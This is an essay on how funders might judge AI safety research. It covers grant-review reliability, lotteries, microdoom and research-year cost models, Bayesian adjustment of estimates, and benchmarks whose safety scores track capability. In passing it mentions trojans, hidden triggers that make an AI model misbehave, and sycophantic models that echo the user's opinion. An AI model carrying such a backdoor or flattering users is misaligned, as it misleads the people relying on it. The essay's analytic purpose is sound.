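They also measured how well the score separated the more cited half of the grants from the less cited half. If someone picked one grant at random from each half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

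The two analyses are compatible, because even a weak tendency shows up clearly in the averages of a sample this large, though it is little help in choosing between two good applications. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of ways to fund science, suggests that panels may be able to recognise the top 2% and the weak applications but not rank those in between. It also mentions that the result for the top 2% may reflect fame rather than the panels' judgement, since famous scientists attract both good scores and citations.

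Fang and his colleagues may have slightly understated how well the scores predict results, because they pooled grants from different fields. A good paper in a small field may get fewer citations than an average one in a large field. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants within the same field.

### The missing projects

Both analyses cover only projects that the NIH funded, because a refused project may never happen. They therefore can't compare the applications reviewers would fund with those they would refuse, which is probably the distinction reviewers help most with. Scores look less informative when the weak applications are left out.

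Looking only at funded projects can also distort the relation between scores and results. The NIH sometimes funds applications with poor scores. If its staff choose these exceptions well, the poorly scored grants in the data will be unusually good, and the scores will seem less predictive than they are. But Fang and his colleagues note that such grants often start late and with reduced budgets. That could harm the research and make the scores seem more predictive.

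Cortes and Lawrence could partly avoid these problems, because a rejected paper reports research that is already done and can be published elsewhere. They found 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS had rejected in 2014 and counted their citations seven years later. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak but real one among rejected papers (0.22). The reviewers were better at spotting poor papers than at picking out the most influential ones, and they made some big mistakes. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

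An AI safety funder could follow up the projects it rejects in the same way, since some of them will get funding elsewhere. It would need a more relevant measure than citations, and it would have to consider that the other funder's money may have changed the result.

### Scoring before discussion

Panels usually discuss applications before scoring them, which makes their members agree more. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured this effect on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Discussion raised agreement within panels to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, which means that different panels agreed no more than they would by chance.

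Hesselberg and colleagues warn that reviewers may simply be deferring to a senior member or to whoever spoke first. Discussion is still useful, because one reviewer may have noticed a mistake that the others missed. But a funder should have everyone write down a score before the discussion and keep those scores, so that it can tell later whether the panel agreed from the start.

### Training and clearer criteria

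There is little evidence that training reviewers improves agreement. In the randomised trial *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, some reviewers received feedback on their own scoring and others received only general feedback. Agreement was equally poor in both groups. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training, which found no clear evidence that any method was effective.

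The study's data suggest that training reviewers to use the scale would not change most of their disagreement, which depended on the combination of reviewer and application. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from lasting habits of particular reviewers, such as being strict. Correcting every reviewer's strictness would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%.

Expert reviews showed about 15% more disagreement than other reviews, perhaps because experts see more to argue about or because funders send them the hardest applications. Reviews in which the reviewer had to study the application in depth showed 6% less disagreement.

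Hesselberg and colleagues expect somewhat more from clear criteria and examples of what earns each score, though still only small gains. This supports Green-Lowe's case for rubrics. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers score rigour, clarity, originality and significance separately, and that the committee decide how to combine the scores. Reviewers who agree on all four would no longer give different totals just because one cares more about originality.

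### What to do with a split panel

Suppose five reviewers all give one agenda a 3 and give another 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1, so both average 3. The first agenda is probably mediocre, while the second is either very good or very bad, depending on which reviewers are right. A public evaluation that gives only the average hides this difference. If it also gives the individual scores and the reasons for the highest and lowest, donors can see whether the reviewers disagree about the team or about when dangerous AI will arrive, and they may have their own view on the point in dispute.

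A funder could also support the second agenda because two reviewers are enthusiastic, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's algorithm allows. The argument for this is that a new idea may look foolish to most experts at first.

Reviewers can also be enthusiastic about bad projects. If each of five reviewers independently has a 10% chance of falling for a worthless project, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will. Capping each reviewer's budget reduces the money lost to such mistakes. In its 2021 experiment, NeurIPS used another safeguard by accepting a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a fatal flaw. This let in 92 extra papers and kept out four that one committee had accepted. An AI safety funder could use a similar rule and let any reviewer stop a project by showing that it might do serious harm, for instance by helping people build more dangerous systems.

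### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't tell which of the good applications are best, a funder could use a *modified lottery*, in which reviewers remove the weak applications and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. *Research Funding* argues for one at the NIH. Pier and her co-authors also recommend one, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*. New Zealand's Health Research Council was using a lottery for its Explorer Grants by 2016.

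A lottery saves reviewers the hours they would spend on distinctions they can't make, and it gives an unfashionable applicant the same chance as a well-connected one. If chance alone decides who gets the money, a funder can also compare winners with losers years later to estimate what its grants achieved. With ordinary grants, the winners may do better only because they were better to begin with.

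But a lottery makes no use of what the reviewers noticed. A 54% chance of picking the better project is only a small advantage, but a funder who has already paid for the reviews can use the scores at no extra cost. In Li and Agha's data, scores also predicted the most highly cited papers a little better than they predicted citations in general. This matters if most of a field's value comes from a few exceptional projects, as many AI safety donors believe.

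A lottery is also harder to defend when there are few applicants. The NIH can draw from thousands of applications and expect good and bad picks to balance out, but a donor drawing lots among four organisations might fund the worst one. Lotteries make most sense for small grants to individuals, such as six months of support for recent graduates, where a fund has many similar applications and knows little about each.

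### Measuring agreement in AI safety

These experiments did not test AI safety funders, so their numbers may not apply to them. AI safety grantmakers might agree with each other more than NIH reviewers do, because their applicants differ more. A grantmaker who has interviewed a team and called its references also knows more than someone who has only read a proposal. But agreement could also be lower, because AI safety researchers disagree about which problem they should be solving, while NIH reviewers mostly agree about what medical research is for.

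A funder could measure how far reviewers agree by having two teams score the same organisations without consulting each other. With only 30 organisations, the estimate would be very rough. If the measured correlation between the two sets of scores were 0.3, the true correlation could be anything from zero to about 0.6. To get a more precise estimate, several funders would have to pool their results, or one funder would have to repeat the exercise over several rounds.

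Starting with scores that funders already have might be cheaper. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates how noisy reviewing was at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, using the conference's ordinary reviews from 2017 to 2025. To check the method, it simulated two committees with three reviewers per paper, and they disagreed about as often as the real committees did at NeurIPS in 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund's records could give a first estimate for AI safety, at least for applications that several managers scored. That estimate would probably be biased, because managers chose which applications to score and may have seen each other's scores first.

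## Estimating the expected value of research

Even if a panel agrees that one group deserves a 4 and another a 3, a donor still won't know whether the better group would do slightly more good with $1 million or a hundred times as much. The donor needs an estimate of how much good each group would do, measured in a common unit. Nobody knows in advance whether research will work, so the estimate has to be an *expected value*, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A project with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 90% chance of having no effect has an expected value of 100 lives saved.

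Evaluators have used several units to measure the value of AI safety work. Some estimate how much the work lowers the chance of catastrophe, which is the final goal, but these estimates depend almost entirely on guesses. Others count something easier to measure, such as years of research or minutes of video, without estimating how much those reduce the risk.

### Microdooms per dollar

A *microdoom* is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves about 8,000 lives in expectation. An evaluator can use the unit to measure the value of a technical paper, a law or a training course, so in principle a donor could compare everything in the field.

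For a research agenda, the evaluator multiplies four numbers and divides by the cost:

chance of success × chance of adoption × risk reduction if adopted × counterfactual share ÷ cost

The chance of adoption is the probability that AI companies use the method, given that the research succeeds. The risk reduction is how far the probability of catastrophe falls if they do. The counterfactual share is the part of that reduction that would not have happened without the funding. Multiplying the result by a million converts it to microdooms.

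Suppose the invented monitoring group now wants $10 million for a full research agenda, and two evaluators make separate estimates.

| | Optimist | Sceptic | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Chance of adoption | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Risk reduction if adopted | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Counterfactual share | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Microdooms averted | 750 | 1 | 750 |
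| Microdooms per $1 million | 75 | 0.1 | 750 |

Both evaluators could defend their numbers. The optimist might have heard from security staff who want the method, while the sceptic doubts that companies will slow down their programmers and expects the companies' own researchers to invent something similar soon. But the four disagreements multiply into a 750-fold gap between their estimates. If a letter from an AI company persuaded the sceptic to raise the chance of adoption to 0.5, the gap would still be 150-fold.

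A donor who thinks each evaluator equally likely to be right should expect about 375 microdooms, the average of 750 and 1. The sceptic's figure barely affects this average. In general, an expected value depends mostly on the most optimistic view that the donor takes seriously.

The formula also treats its inputs as independent. A company careful enough to adopt the monitor may be the one least likely to cause a catastrophe, in which case the risk reduction should be smaller than for an average company. The figure of 75 microdooms per $1 million is an average over the whole agenda, but the first $1 million might pay only for a pilot study.

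### A real calculation, and two slips in it

Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, published a calculation of this kind for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). He started with a 12% chance that someone builds AI with general human abilities before 2030. He gave a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain and a 90% chance that DeepMind would then be the company to do it. Because the centre's founder had gone to work at DeepMind, Sempere guessed that the centre had raised the chance of a good outcome there from 50% to 55%.

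He reported a risk reduction of 0.081%, or 810 microdooms. His inputs give twice that (0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.162%). He seems to have multiplied by the original 50% as well as by the improvement of five percentage points.

Sempere then replaced the single numbers with ranges, such as 1% to 30% for the first, and reported 0.52%, about six times his earlier result. Redoing the calculation with his ranges gives about 0.052%, so he probably misplaced a decimal point. With both errors corrected, switching to ranges reduces the estimate to about a third of its previous value instead of raising it sixfold.

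If GiveWell published a cost per life saved that was ten times too low, readers could spot the mistake by comparing the figure with other studies of the same programme. Nobody has an intuition for whether a think tank averts 500 microdooms or 5,000, so a tenfold error can go unnoticed even in careful work. But anyone can find the error, because Sempere published every input.

To value a microdoom, he cited an estimate by another researcher, Linch Zhang, that donors should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion to lower the risk by 0.01%, which is $1 million to $10 million per microdoom. The optimist's figure of about $13,000 is far below that range, so by Zhang's standard the optimist should fund the monitoring group. The sceptic's figure of $10 million is at the top of the range.

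### Quality-adjusted research years

An evaluator can avoid guessing the probability of catastrophe by measuring the amount of research instead. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models of this kind for programmes that bring people into the field. Their unit is the *quality-adjusted research year*, or QARY. One QARY is a year's work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

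The model counts a professor's year of work as ten scientist's years and a PhD student's as a tenth of a scientist's year. It reduces the value of research by 20% for each year of delay and allows for the chance that people leave the field. It then adds up the value of the research over a career, with and without the programme, and takes the difference.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* begins with a simplified case in which a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years on adversarial robustness. Without the programme, they would work on something irrelevant to safety. Ignoring delay and dropouts, the programme produces 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

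The full model gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Comparison: a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
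| Comparison: a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The modellers estimated that one scientist could produce 84 research years in a year. They assumed that the scientist would be ten times as able as the average and would work on trojans (hidden triggers that make an AI model misbehave), a topic they treated as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these factors gives 100, which the discount for time and productivity reduces to 84. The factor of ten for relevance was the center's opinion. A donor who thought trojans only as relevant as adversarial robustness would estimate 17 QARYs per $1 million instead of 170.

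The modellers acknowledge that switching between two plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. They also say that most inputs were first guesses made after "a short moment of thought", and that they hadn't discussed the numbers for the Atlas Fellowship with its main organisers, who were too busy. One reader asked which inputs came from the center's own views and which from evidence such as surveys of participants. Another couldn't find the tenfold difference in ability in the published code.

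The order of the programmes is less sensitive to assumptions than the estimates themselves. The estimate for undergraduate stipends fell from 18,000 QARYs per $1 million to 340 after accounting for delay, productivity and dropouts, but the four student programmes stayed in the same order. All four try to turn students into researchers, so many errors affect their estimates in similar ways. The main exception is the student group, which comes first if research is very urgent and joint last if it isn't, because it includes PhD students who can start sooner.

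QARYs are most useful for comparing similar programmes. They cover only technical research, so an evaluator can't use them to assess a group that briefs ministers. They also count researchers' time rather than their findings. A year spent on sparse autoencoders counts the same before and after DeepMind's disappointing test, unless the evaluator lowers the weight for that topic.

QARYs are easy to use, which can hide how much an estimate depends on one assumption. In the discussion of *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, which covers a programme where newcomers try out research, a commenter assumed that each new researcher would contribute ten QARYs. At $30,000 per new researcher, that gives 333 QARYs per $1 million, almost the same as the undergraduate stipends. Assuming three QARYs per researcher would give 100 per $1 million.

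### Sempere's evaluations of organisations

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) wanted to see how close he could get to GiveWell's comparisons of whole organisations. He looked at groups that try to improve the distant future, mostly ones that Larks had not covered. For each, he listed the questions that someone would have to answer to estimate its impact, and answered them tentatively. He did not produce numbers that could rank the groups.

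Sempere made the most progress evaluating the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how people could produce food if a nuclear war blocked out the sun. The alliance had published a model that gave about 95% confidence that extra money would do more good there than in AI safety. Sempere put his own inputs into a similar model and got about 50%. He distrusted the 95% figure but was glad to have "something to disagree about", and he thought 50% was still a fairly good result for the alliance. He couldn't determine whether its staff did good work, since some of his colleagues doubted it and he wasn't an expert.

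For LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, he had to invent a conversion rate, and supposed that 100 votes on posts were worth two weeks of a researcher's time. At that rate, the 40,000 votes in 2020 represented about 17 years of research, from a site with around six staff. He noted that many of the posts might have appeared elsewhere anyway, in which case much of the credit would not belong to the site.

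80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, was difficult to evaluate for another reason. It counted the people who had changed careers because of it, but believed that these changes were only a minority of its impact. An evaluator might estimate that the countable part is, say, a fifth of the total and multiply by five, but Sempere had found that this leads to large errors.

He was tempted to defer to Open Philanthropy on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington that had received $55 million from the funder in 2019 and $8 million more in 2021. Deferring saves time, but it leaves donors relying on a private judgement again.

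Sempere also published his error rate. He made two significant mistakes and about six minor ones in a review of 24 grants, and significant errors about at least three of the ten prize-winning forum posts he evaluated.

### Asking researchers to compare

It may be easier to say that one paper is worth ten times as much as another than to say what either is worth. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers each spent one to two hours comparing 15 very different research documents in pairs. An app then calculated a value for each document from their answers.

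The app had to handle inconsistent answers. For example, a researcher might say that A is worth ten times B and that B is worth five times C, which implies that A is worth 50 times C, but say 10 when asked to compare A and C directly. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) later proposed a statistical model for turning such answers into values.

The answers varied widely between researchers, and also when Sempere put similar comparisons to the same person in different ways. According to the discussion under *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, so he valued his top document about 126,000 times as much as his bottom one. Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6, a ratio of about four trillion. If a donor averaged the two sets of values, the result would mostly reflect Leech's ratings of his top documents.

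Sempere's second experiment that year used Open Philanthropy's nine large AI safety grants from 2018. The grants were old enough for the six participants to know something about how they had turned out. The participants estimated the grants' relative value with the app, and again by comparing each grant to a reference such as a year of Paul Christiano's work. Both times they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer.

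Sempere was very surprised that one person's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap in 19 of 45 cases. This should have been rare if people really were 90% sure of their ranges. Unlike the panels described earlier, which disagreed with each other, these researchers contradicted their own estimates, and did so about grants whose results were already partly known.

After an hour's discussion, participants gave new estimates, which mostly agreed. For the grant to the governance centre, then at Oxford, all six ranges overlapped. This overlap is weak evidence of agreement, because one range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and would have overlapped with almost any other. Another ran from −16 to 54, so that participant thought the grant might have done harm. Sempere considered the agreement a weak sign of accuracy and suggested having a separate group make its own estimates.

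The whole experiment took only 20 to 40 hours, or three to five hours per grant. Sempere calculated that roughly one full-time worker could evaluate all the grants the effective altruism movement made in a year, which he guessed numbered 300 to 1,000. For important decisions, he recommended spelling out how a grant would lead to its effect, as he had done for the governance centre, so that others could challenge each step.

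### Minutes of video

In 2025 Manifund, the platform that lets regrantors give money away, tried to begin a "GiveWell for AI safety" with something it could count. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated how much attention video makers got for each dollar they spent. The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

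The last three factors are weights. The audience weight is 1 for an average person and higher for someone more influential. The fidelity weight measures how well the video gets its point across, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, probably the best-known maker of AI safety videos. The message weight runs from −1 to 1, depending on how much the evaluator agrees with the message viewers take away.

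Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, Abramovitch and Chen calculated that a dollar would buy ten minutes if spent on paying people the world's average income to watch videos, and about eight if spent on YouTube advertising. Neither figure includes the cost of making the videos.

Errors can also arise in the countable inputs, which seem less uncertain than the audience weight, normally anything from 0.1 to 100. A creator of short videos replied that the analysis had understated his viewing time by a factor of about ten and put his spending at $24,000 when it was $8,000. His figures raised his score from 18 to 389, which would move him from far below the good channels to above them. He also pointed out that the analysis had credited one podcast with the 17 million views of its publisher's entire channel, when the podcast itself had about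 one million.

He also objected to the weights, which made his YouTube work look about 60 times worse than Miles's, even though his second most watched video was an interview with Miles. Correcting the data can't resolve this objection, but the spreadsheet was public, so readers could change the weights and see how the ranking changed.

Abramovitch and Chen acknowledged that they had measured average cost-effectiveness and that donors would rather know what an additional dollar would achieve. A channel may score very well but have no use for a donation because it already earns enough from advertising. To get from minutes watched to reduced risk, someone also still has to estimate whether a person who watches for an hour will do anything differently, and how much that lowers the risk.

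### What a test is worth

Much AI safety research is valuable because it helps people make better decisions. Economists call the gain from deciding with better knowledge the *value of information*.

Suppose deploying a new AI system brings a gain of 8 if the system is safe and a loss of 100 if it isn't, and there is a 10% chance that it isn't. The expected value of deployment is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.8, so a sensible company declines and gets nothing. Now suppose a research group offers a perfect test. The company deploys the system only if it passes, which happens 90% of the time, so the expected value rises from 0 to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The test is therefore worth 7.2, even though it doesn't make any system safer.

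A test can miss some dangerous systems and still be useful. If it misses a fifth of them and never raises a false alarm, the average result is 7.2 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.2. If it misses more than 72%, deploying the systems that pass does more harm than good on average, so the company should not deploy whatever the result, and the test has no value.

Even a perfect test is worth nothing if the company will deploy whatever the result, because the average outcome is −2.8 with or without the test. An evaluator therefore has to forecast whether companies will act on the result as well as how accurate the test will be. The test is worth most when a company would deploy without it but would follow its result, because the average outcome then rises from −2.8 to 7.2, a gain of 10.

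Donors can treat a grant as a test too. Sempere suspected that most new organisations achieve little and a few achieve a great deal, and he thought two years might be enough to tell them apart. If so, funders should support many new groups and then stop funding most of them. He wasn't sure this would work outside Silicon Valley, where investors can look at revenue and user growth. The test doesn't help a funder that can't tell which groups are good after two years, or that is unwilling to stop funding any of them.

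### Research that does harm

The four inputs in the microdoom formula can't be negative, so the formula can't show that an agenda is harmful, even though safety research can speed up dangerous capabilities. The monitoring group might succeed so well that companies feel comfortable giving AI programmers much more freedom sooner than they otherwise would.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and that it would raise the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms. The expected harm is then 1,000 microdooms. Even on the optimist's figures, the agenda is now worth 750 − 1,000 = −250, and a larger budget could increase the harm. Nobody can measure that 10% any better than the other inputs, but leaving it out means assuming it is zero.

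Policy work carries similar risks. When Open Philanthropy funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it worried that the think tank might draw attention to AI in a way that led to premature and harmful regulation. Sempere read the think tank's testimony to Congress and found it careful, though he couldn't tell whether it had changed any policy.

Negative values also make estimates harder to combine. Sempere had planned to take the geometric mean of his researchers' estimates, which is a sensible way to average numbers that differ by orders of magnitude. This doesn't work if some of the numbers are negative, so he had to find another method.

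### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

The sceptic's estimate of one microdoom for $10 million works out to $1,250 per life saved in expectation. That is cheaper than GiveWell's top charities, which spend thousands of dollars per life saved and are supported by randomised trials. A donor might wonder whether the method is flawed if even a sceptic's inputs make a speculative agenda look better than bed nets.

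Holden Karnofsky's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) argues that how far to trust an estimate depends on how much evidence supports it. It compares a new restaurant, with three reviews averaging five stars, to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant more.

BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, treated each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews got (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews got 4.88. The extra reviews represent what one would expect of a beer before anyone had tasted it, which statisticians call a *prior*.

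For charities, Karnofsky proposed combining the estimate with a prior for how much good such projects usually do. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. If both follow a bell curve, the adjusted figure is an average of the two, each weighted by one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

adjusted = (prior ÷ s² + estimate ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the prior and e is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. A rougher estimate has a larger e and so gets less weight.

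Microdoom estimates differ by orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to use their logarithms to base 10. Suppose a donor's prior is centred on one microdoom per $1 million, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This means that about two thirds of agendas avert between 0.3 and 3. The optimist's estimate is 75, whose logarithm is 1.875. If its standard deviation is 1.5, it could easily be 30 times too high or too low. The calculation is

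(0 ÷ 0.25 + 1.875 ÷ 2.25) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.25 + 1 ÷ 2.25) = 0.19

and 10 to the power of 0.19 is about 1.5. After the adjustment, the donor should think it equally likely that the true figure is above or below 1.5 microdooms per $1 million. (The expected value is higher, about 2.8, because a small chance of very large effects pulls up the average.)

The same adjustment raises the sceptic's estimate from 0.1 to about 0.8. The two evaluators' estimates were 750 times apart and now differ by a factor of two. A donor who instead cut every estimate by 90% "to be conservative" would have got 7.5 and 0.01, which are still 750 times apart. Karnofsky objected to such rules of thumb because they ignore both how rough the estimate is and how far it is from what one would normally expect.

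The adjustment also protects donors from the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency to overestimate whichever of many options looks best. Suppose ten agendas are equally good and an evaluator's estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 on the same scale. The highest estimate will typically be more than 100 times too high, because it belongs to the agenda the evaluator overestimated most. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) mentions Karnofsky's post and an article by Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, as earlier discussions of the problem among donors.

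### Where the prior comes from

The prior in the example is as much a guess as the estimate. BeerAdvocate can calculate the average score of its beers, but nobody has a list of research agendas with the number of microdooms each averted. If the prior's standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the adjusted figure would be 8.7 instead of 1.5.

David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, showed how much this matters even in global health. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed it described a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity of this kind would need about $4,500 to save a life if nearly all their costs lay within a 10,000-fold range, but about $260 if they lay within a tenfold range. Barry thought this was the real disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which was more willing to rely on published estimates.

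Karnofsky accepted that he couldn't usefully state a prior for charities. He thought his intuition took in more information than a formula could, and he preferred to state it openly and let others argue with it. That is honest, but an outsider can't check an intuition, and Karnofsky admitted that people can use their intuitions as an excuse to believe what they like.

The shape of the prior also matters. With a bell curve, the adjusted value of an extreme claim can fall as the claimed benefit grows. In Karnofsky's example, the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a benefit of X with a standard error of X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Karnofsky liked this result because it stops a stranger from extracting money by promising an absurdly large benefit.

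Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, agreed that estimates need adjusting but said that a bell curve was the wrong shape for such cases, even on a logarithmic scale. This matters for AI safety because if a few agendas are thousands of times better than the typical one, a donor whose prior nearly rules them out will miss them. Karnofsky's adjustment is a good reason to discount the optimist's 75 heavily, but the exact figure of 1.5 is no more reliable than its inputs.

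More evidence can justify a higher figure. Karnofsky gave most weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of argument. If four independent methods all gave 75 microdooms, each with the same error as before, the adjusted figure would rise from 1.5 to about 3.8. Four estimates from colleagues who had read the same forum posts would raise it much less.

### Should evaluators publish rough numbers?

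Ord also thought Karnofsky had confused the question of whether to maximise expected value with that of how to calculate it. Amodei replied in the comments that expected value can be the right goal even though writing down probabilities and payoffs is often a poor way to reach it. A donor may do better with simpler rules, such as supporting people who have done good work before.

Experience with aid programmes, where the data are far better, gives some support to his caution. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that a leading source of such estimates for aid had serious faults. In *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects*, a 2023 forum discussion, one participant made a similar argument about public evaluations. The participant wanted grantmakers to make quick calculations to clarify their own intuitions, but doubted that the results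 would help anyone else because the uncertainty was so large. Readers would probably repeat a published figure of 75 microdooms per $1 million more often than the caveat that it might be 0.1.

But publishing these estimates has also let other people check them. Sempere could see which of the food alliance's assumptions he rejected, a video maker could correct his own viewing figures, and a reader of the QARY model could ask where its assumption about ability was. In a private spreadsheet, the same mistakes might have decided a grant without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to publish the inputs, but a much weaker reason to publish a ranking, except perhaps of programmes as similar as the ones for students.

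A donor can also use rough numbers to decide what to investigate. Suppose a donor will pay up to $1 million per microdoom and mostly believes the sceptic, whose estimate for the $10 million agenda is one microdoom. The estimate would have to reach ten to justify the grant. No experiment available today will settle whether adoption would cut the risk by 0.01 or 0.001. But if an AI company promised to use the method, the chance of adoption might rise from 0.1 to 0.5. If no company was working on anything similar, the counterfactual share might also rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Together, these changes would raise the sceptic's estimate to 12.5 microdooms, and the donor could look into both questions with a few phone calls.

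## Finding evidence before the payoff arrives

A donor who funded the $10 million monitoring agenda would like to learn later whether the optimist or the sceptic was right about it. The final outcome will hardly help, because a catastrophe may leave nobody alive to learn from it, and the absence of one is only weak evidence that the agenda worked. Suppose that the agenda, if it works, lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%. The chance of no catastrophe is then 91% if the agenda works and 90% if it doesn't. A donor who initially gave the agenda a 50% chance of working should raise that to only 50.3% if no catastrophe happens.

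Evaluators can't run a randomised trial, because an AI catastrophe can happen only once and nobody will see what would have happened if the donor had kept the money. They therefore use *proxies*, which are things they can measure now in place of a result they can't yet observe.

### What the usual proxies miss

| Proxy | What a high figure suggests | How it can be high when the safety value is low |
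| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations | Other researchers found the work worth mentioning | The authors are famous |
| Acceptance at a conference | A few reviewers thought the paper sound and new | Nobody asked whether it would make AI safer |
| Adoption by companies or governments | Someone with the power to act found the work useful | A company adopts a test that its models pass anyway |
| Replication | The result is real | The result is real but doesn't matter |
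| Researchers trained | More people can work on the problem | They would have come anyway, or they leave to make AI more capable |

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied citations of 31 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing AI models. Only 39% of the benchmarks' code repositories ran without changes. Benchmarks got more citations if their authors were prominent or their code ran straight away, but not if the code was better written. A donor who counts citations may therefore be measuring how prominent the researchers are and how easily their code runs.

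Adoption is better evidence, because a company that uses a method usually has to spend staff time on it. But companies also adopt tests that measure the wrong thing. The BBQ benchmark, for example, might state only that Maria and John both go to the gym, then ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, report that BBQ's accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies give for a new commercial model. Yet its rankings of models are closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A model that answers "John" may be sexist or may just reason badly.

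Replication is most useful when it fails. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) first tested seven models and found that those good at recognising harmless behaviour by AI agents tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02 and the apparent trade-off disappeared. A donor who had paid for a solution to it would have wasted the money. Even if the correlation had held up, the donor would have needed another reason to think it mattered.

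### Safety scores that rise with ability

Many research groups report progress as a higher score on a safety benchmark. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether such scores rise simply because models become more capable. They put models' scores on 12 ability benchmarks, including maths problems and exam questions, on the same scale. They then gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of the 12 that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. Finally, they compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

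| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | The model knows everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers match human preferences | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It doesn't rely on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
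| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA measured general ability about as well as the tests designed for it. The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse.

Truthful answers can still be valuable when the correlation is high, but a company could have raised the score by training a larger model, so a research group can't claim much of the rise as its counterfactual impact. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't guarantee quality either, since a badly designed test might correlate with nothing.

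Their results on calibration, how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, suggest a better way to use such scores. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across different language models, so it mostly reflected differences in the models' knowledge. But researchers often use it to compare two techniques on one model, where it may isolate calibration quite well. A donor should therefore ask a group how much its method improved a given model and how it affected that model's general ability.

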